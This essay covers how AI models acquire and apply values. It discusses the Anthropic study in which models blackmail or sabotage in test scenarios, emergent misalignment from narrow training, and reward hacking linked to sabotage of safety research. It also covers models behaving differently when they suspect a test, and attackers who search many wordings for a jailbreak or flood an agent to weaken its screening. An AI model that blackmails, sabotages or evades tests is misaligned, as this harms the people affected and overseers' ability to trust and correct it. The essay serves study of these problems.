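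Removing every bias may not be the right aim. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers who correct biases have to decide which ones a model should keep, and suggests judging each by how well it works in practice. A bias towards inaction might be useful in a model that can't check a user's story, though it is harder to think of a use for a bias towards the word "no".

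### Training on reasons

A model can learn to do the right thing in familiar cases without learning anything that helps in new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether examples that include reasons work better than examples of good behaviour alone.

They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong in three fictional situations, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model is handling a company's email when it learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. On average it took the unethical option 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it in different ways:

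- About 10,000 examples of a model declining similar temptations reduced the rate to 15%.
- Similar examples in which the model also discussed its values and obligations reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.
- A much smaller set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, worked as well as the largest set of temptations.

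The advice examples are the best evidence that reasons carry over to new cases. They were all conversations in which the user faced the dilemma, whereas in the tests the model itself was tempted and could act. The model trained on the advice examples also did best overall in a broader check for bad behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but behaved badly in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

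The most important step in producing the advice was having a model rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate after training was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

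These experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the reasons. To get responses with more ethical discussion, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as being honest or leaving final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. The responses may therefore have differed in the values they expressed as well as in how fully they explained them. Rewriting could also have improved the advice in ways unrelated to its reasons. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain why several of their methods work, and that their tests cover a limited range of situations.

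It is also unclear how much deliberation this training saves. The advice came to 3 million tokens, as much text as a model would write in reasoning through 6,000 moral decisions if each took 500 tokens. A widely used model would soon make up for that, even counting the extra work of producing the material and training on it. But the training saves deliberation only if the trained model can skip the reasoning. In one published example, the trained model considers five options at length before accepting that the engineer may wipe it. Training may have taught the model a better way of thinking about such cases rather than a ready refusal. Researchers could find out by making the model act without writing anything first.

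### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change far more than the developers intended. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a well-behaved model trained on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws starts praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. When they trained a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared.

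The code was the same in both cases, so the apparent reason for writing it must have made the difference. This fits Anthropic's results. Examples of a behavior seem to teach a model something about why anyone would behave that way, and the model applies this lesson well beyond the examples. A new receptionist who sees a colleague pocket a lost wallet might likewise draw conclusions about how to behave in other situations.

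How often such models misbehave depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on one set of questions but 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance, which suggests that the first set was unusually likely to expose misbehavior. Other training material can have larger effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

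The kind of bad behaviour also depends on the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) examines how teaching a model one narrow stance, even with data that looks harmless, can give it a broader ideology that its developers didn't choose.

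Researchers disagree about why narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and the narrow examples strengthen a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this by identifying a pattern of activity inside the model that existed before the narrow training. Blocking that pattern during training prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding it to a model that hadn't had the narrow training produced the misbehaviour. Other explanations emphasise the intention that the examples imply or the mechanics of training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* argues that researchers can't yet decide between the explanations, because the evidence for each comes from different models and data.

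The same thing can happen when nobody supplies bad examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) discusses models that learned to exploit flaws in how training scored their work. At about the same point in training, they began trying to sabotage safety research.

More training can undo much of the damage, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes several quick ways to do it, but the repair may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then passed the usual tests but still occasionally misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding material. Like a person's old habit, the misbehaviour had become tied to a setting, so a test in any other setting would miss it.

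### Written guidance for models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour.

Hooker wanted a short moral code because people struggle to learn a long one. A language model can probably learn a much longer one, but if McDowell is right that rules can't capture what a kind person knows, even a very long moral code will leave some cases out. Reading the code is also not enough to tell which values a model has learned.

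### When a model suspects a test

Tests of behaviour can reveal more, as long as a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose original training came before Anthropic published its report on the blackmail scenario, so those models couldn't recognise the scenario from the report. But a model can suspect that it is being tested even if it has never read about the test.

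Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model breaks a rule in 3% of test scenarios, compared with 40% for its predecessor, but also identifies 96% of the scenarios as likely tests. The drop in violations may then overstate the improvement, because the new model might break the rule more often when it doesn't detect a test.

The overall violation rate of 3% then doesn't determine the rate in the 4% of scenarios where the model had no such suspicion. That rate would be 75% if all the violations happened in those scenarios, and zero if they all happened in the other 96%.

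Researchers can narrow this range by comparing scenarios in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. But a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and the scenarios where it doesn't mention a test may differ in other ways, for example by offering less temptation. A more direct check would be to record how often the model breaks the rule during ordinary work, where the people relying on it have no reason to stage a test.

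## Whether an AI agent could hold values without a cost on every decision

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A superhuman machine might want to cure every disease or to make as many paperclips as possible. But the thesis concerns only which agents are possible, not which would survive competition. If a machine with complex values had to consult them before every decision and a paperclip maker didn't, the paperclip maker would decide faster and might end up controlling most of the world's resources.

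### Why simple goals might win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined people running copies of their minds on computers and buying mental skills, such as arithmetic or managing their own lives, from specialist programs. Anyone who preferred to do these things herself would, like someone who knits her own cardigans, be less efficient than her competitors and lose out to them over time. In a second scenario, the most successful minds do nothing but dull, repetitive work, and humour, love and games die out. Bostrom used these scenarios to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing things people value, and didn't predict that either would happen.

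*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares such minds to "Spiegelman's monster", a strand of RNA from a laboratory experiment. The RNA came from a virus, but most of its genes were useless in a test tube that supplied everything it needed to copy itself. Shorter strands took over because they copied faster.

These arguments are mainly about the resources that agents spend on what they value, such as an afternoon spent knitting. An agent can also lose money by refusing profitable work. If an AI bookkeeper turns away a client who wants to hide his income, it loses the fee however quickly it refuses. Moral heuristics can reduce only the computation that the bookkeeper uses to work out whether the request is honest, not the fee it loses or the resources that agents spend on what they value.

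### Copying the winner's strategy

One reply is that an agent with rich values can do whatever an agent with simple values does, then use the resources it gains for different ends. The AI researcher paulfchristiano named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), building on an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people form 99 groups that each compete as well as the AI does, no group has any reason to fall behind it, so people should keep 99% of the total. They can gather resources before deciding what they want in the long run.

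On this view, complex values put an agent at little disadvantage, because it needs to consult them only when it uses the resources it has gained. paulfchristiano thinks this isn't strictly true but is close enough to act on, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people also want to enjoy life now. If they invested a tenth of their resources in the future while the AI invested everything, the AI's share of total investment would be about 9% instead of 1%. He expects this to be a one-time advantage. Another is that agents with simple, explicit values might find it easier to make deals with one another.

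The most important exception for moral values is when they restrict how an agent gets its resources. An agent that wants to cure a disease can get rich first and work on the cure afterwards. It can't postpone honesty, because someone who lies for ten years to make her fortune and then stops hasn't been honest. paulfchristiano accepts that strong scruples like this probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to stop agents who don't share them. So an agent can postpone thinking about its distant aims, but it needs rules against lying and harming people from the start.

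Such rules can be an advantage, because people prefer to deal with someone who keeps her word, provided they can tell that she will. Bostrom suggests that auditors might one day verify a mind's qualities by inspecting it directly, which could take far fewer resources than proving them through showy displays.

Rules can also save computation by leaving a planner with fewer plans to compare. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible plans. If a rule excludes three options at every step, 16,807 remain. But Kanwal and colleagues point out that a plan that affects more people or reaches further ahead has more chances to break a rule, and that in extreme cases no permissible plan is left.

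### What an agent pays once and what it keeps paying

The cost of having values has several parts. The table uses the example of an AI agent that handles a clinic's messages:

| Part of the cost | When the agent pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the values | Mostly once, in training | Learning to protect patients' privacy |
| Storing them | Once, plus some memory | Keeping what it learned in its weights |
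| Applying them | Each time they matter | Refusing to tell a caller who has an appointment |
| Noticing exceptions | On every decision | Realising that a caller is a paramedic |
| Revising them | When circumstances or values change | Adapting to a new law on medical records |

Learning can take an enormous amount of computation and still add very little to each decision, if the computation is spread over enough decisions. If learning takes a trillion units, it adds 1,000 units per decision over a billion decisions and one unit per decision over a trillion.

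Applying a learned value can add almost no computation to a decision. *orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of a post by a writer called Beren, points out that an agent with a learned policy needs only one pass through its network, instead of a search for a good plan. That pass takes the same computation whether the network has learned to be kind or to make paperclips, so with this design rich values needn't slow the agent down. A policy that works well for one goal may work badly for another, but that matters less for values that ought to stay the same.

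But nobody can notice exceptions in advance, because whether a case is an exception depends on facts about that case. The agent therefore has to check every case, including the many that raise no moral question.

Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where everyone who would hear a particular New Year's Eve party has been invited and is happy for it to go on late. An agent that understands what the ban is for could make an exception for the party. If circumstances changed for good, it could work out a better rule and store that instead. Levine and colleagues compare ways of deciding by how much computation, rule storage and information from other people each requires. In this case the computation is trivial, and most of the effort goes into asking the neighbours.

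*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that keeping a fixed goal takes extra work. As an agent learns more science, it has to keep translating its goal into new concepts, and "paperclip" is not a concept in fundamental physics. The essay concludes that agents that value intelligence for its own sake would tend to outcompete the rest. If so, the paperclip maker has a handicap too, even though its goal is short to state.

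The usual answer is that a paperclip maker can pursue science and computing power as means to more paperclips, without valuing them for their own sake. The essay replies that this doesn't show which agents would last through repeated changes in their own thinking. That is a fair point, but the essay doesn't estimate how large the penalty is. An agent would also need to redo the translation only when its concepts changed, not every time it acted. Someone who learns that octopuses probably feel pain has to rethink what counts as cruelty, but not again at every meal.

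### How much checking adds

Suppose an ordinary decision takes 1,000 units of computation. Before acting, the agent runs a quick screen that takes 1 unit and looks for signs that its stored values may not fit the case. If it finds any, it escalates the case to full deliberation, which takes 5,000 units. When it escalates 1% of cases, checking adds an average of 1 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 51 units to each decision. These figures are invented, and the table shows what happens when they change:

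| Ordinary decision | Screen | Full deliberation | Cases escalated | Units added | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 5,000 | all | 5,000 | 500% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1% | 51 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1% | 51 | 0.51% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 1% | 510 | 5.1% |

At an escalation rate of 1%, nearly all of the added computation comes from deliberation, so a faster screen would hardly reduce it. The last two rows show that as agents take on harder work, acting on values takes a smaller share of their computation if the amount of checking stays the same, but not if it grows in step with the work.

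Some checks, such as whether an email contains a patient's address, take the same amount of work however large the plan is, but checking a whole plan takes more work as the plan grows. In Kanwal and colleagues' model, a plan with twice as many steps and five times as many parties and relationships takes ten times as much work to trace. A planner usually compares many plans before choosing one, though. If it traces 100 plans to find the most effective, then retraces only that one to check it against the planner's values, the check adds about 1% to the work. Checking only the most effective plan no longer saves work if the top plans keep failing.

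Suppose two competing groups of agents start with equal resources and reinvest everything. The first has no values to check and grows by 10% a year. The second checks its values and grows more slowly in proportion to the added cost. After a century, the second group has 39% of the total resources if checking adds 5.1% to its costs, 49% if it adds 0.6%, and 0.04% if the group deliberates about every decision.

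Even with a share of 39%, the second group would be thousands of times richer than when it started. Bostrom distinguishes having a shrinking share of the world from running out of resources altogether, though he doubts that the losers could hold off their competitors indefinitely. The example also assumes that only computation limits growth. Agents that spend most of their time waiting for deliveries, permits or replies from customers would lose much less by checking.

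### The cases the screen misses

An agent could spend almost no effort on checking its decisions if it never escalated any of them to deliberation. It would seem efficient until its stored values led it to make a serious mistake. It is difficult to escalate rarely and still catch the cases where stored values fail. The screen that decides which cases to escalate is also a stored response, and it can be brittle.

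Suppose the clinic's agent gets a message from a patient's account asking to cancel Thursday's appointment. The message looks like thousands of others, so the screen lets it through. But the patient told a nurse last month that her husband reads her email and doesn't want her to see a doctor. If the agent had deliberated fully, it would have read her notes and phoned her, but nothing in the message showed that the case was unusual.

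The harm from missed errors can outweigh the savings from escalating fewer cases. Suppose that an agent's stored values give the wrong answer in 1,000 of a million decisions. When the agent escalates 1% of cases, it catches 900 of these errors and misses 100. Its owner then makes the screen less sensitive, so that the agent escalates only 0.1% of cases and catches 500 errors. This saves 45 million units of computation, or $450 if 1,000 units cost one cent, but the agent now misses 400 more errors. The added harm exceeds the savings if those errors do more than about $1.13 of harm each on average, and one cancelled appointment could do far more than $450 of harm by itself.

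The owner may not find out. At the original setting, the 100 missed cases are among the 990,000 that the agent didn't escalate. If she picked cases at random and deliberated fully about each, she would have to review 9,900 on average to find one missed case. That would take 49.5 million units, almost as much as all the checking the agent did over the million decisions.

A screen can also check what an action might damage, rather than how unusual the case is. It can easily detect that the agent is about to delete records or send money, and escalate all such actions above a certain size. This would catch some serious mistakes in cases that look familiar. It would probably still miss the cancellation, which looks harmless and can normally be reversed by the clinic.

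### How far AI agents resemble people

People are good evidence that a mind with limited time and attention can have rich values without deliberating about them in every decision. Most parents don't deliberate about whether to feed their children. It is less clear from the human case that such values can survive competition. Bostrom points out that couples in developed countries often have far fewer children than they could support, so their values don't maximise reproduction. Such values can persist partly because human generations are long. A digital mind could copy itself almost instantly, and the copies wouldn't need to grow up, so competition could eliminate values that put a mind at a disadvantage much sooner.

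Copying also means that teaching values takes less work. Every child has to learn not to steal, whereas a developer can train one system and run a million copies. But the copies share its faults. A thousand receptionists who each have some wrong ideas about handling lost property will make different mistakes and can correct one another, while a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so asking a second copy may not help. The developer can, however, correct all the copies at once.

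AI agents work fast, so they can sometimes deliberate in emergencies where a person would have to rely on instinct. But they can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Their speed also doesn't help when they need a human decision. If agents refer 1% of a million cases to people who spend five minutes on each, the reviews will take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. In practice, reviewers' time could limit escalation much more than computation does.

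A receptionist learned her habits in places much like the one where she works, but the same AI model may advise a farmer in the morning and a bank in the afternoon, and may use tools that didn't exist when its developers trained it. The model has learned from text about far more situations than anyone could live through, which should help it recognise many cases that would be new to a person. But reading about a situation isn't the same as acting in it and seeing what happens. Tests on retrained models have also shown that a bad habit can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the setting where the model learned it.

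A model also gets different feedback than a person does. In training, a rater or another program often scores its answers, and may score one that sounds kind above one that turns out to be kind. Once the model is in use, a conversation may end long before the advice has any effect. Unlike any individual, developers could follow up thousands of similar decisions and compare the results, but they would still have to decide which results were good.

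People also correct one another's values by arguing, complaining and gossiping. Developers have stronger tools, since they can test a model in private and retrain it, although a model that suspects a test may hide its faults. Accepting correction can also make an AI less effective. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's mistaken wishes will do much worse than one that works out what he really wants and pursues it with superhuman skill. The reply was that the user needn't give detailed orders and could ask the AI to make him money and make sure that he stays in control of it. That might work for a company's profits, but it helps less when someone wants to approve every letter before it goes out.

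The comparison with people is weakest when someone is looking for misfires. A con artist usually gets one or two chances with each victim before the victim becomes suspicious. An attacker can try many wordings on an AI model, and if each conversation starts afresh, the model doesn't become warier. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the model act against its values. Ordinary users will rarely come across one, but an attacker who tries 100,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one, which he can then use on every copy of the model.

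An attacker can also influence the people a model listens to, without changing the model. As paulfchristiano notes, if an AI's values are defined as whatever a certain person wants, the attacker only has to change what that person wants.

The attacker can also make the agent check too often. If he sends enough strange requests to make it escalate 20% of its cases, checking adds 1,001 units to an average decision, which doubles the total. The agent's owner then has a strong reason to make the screen less sensitive, as the attacker wants.
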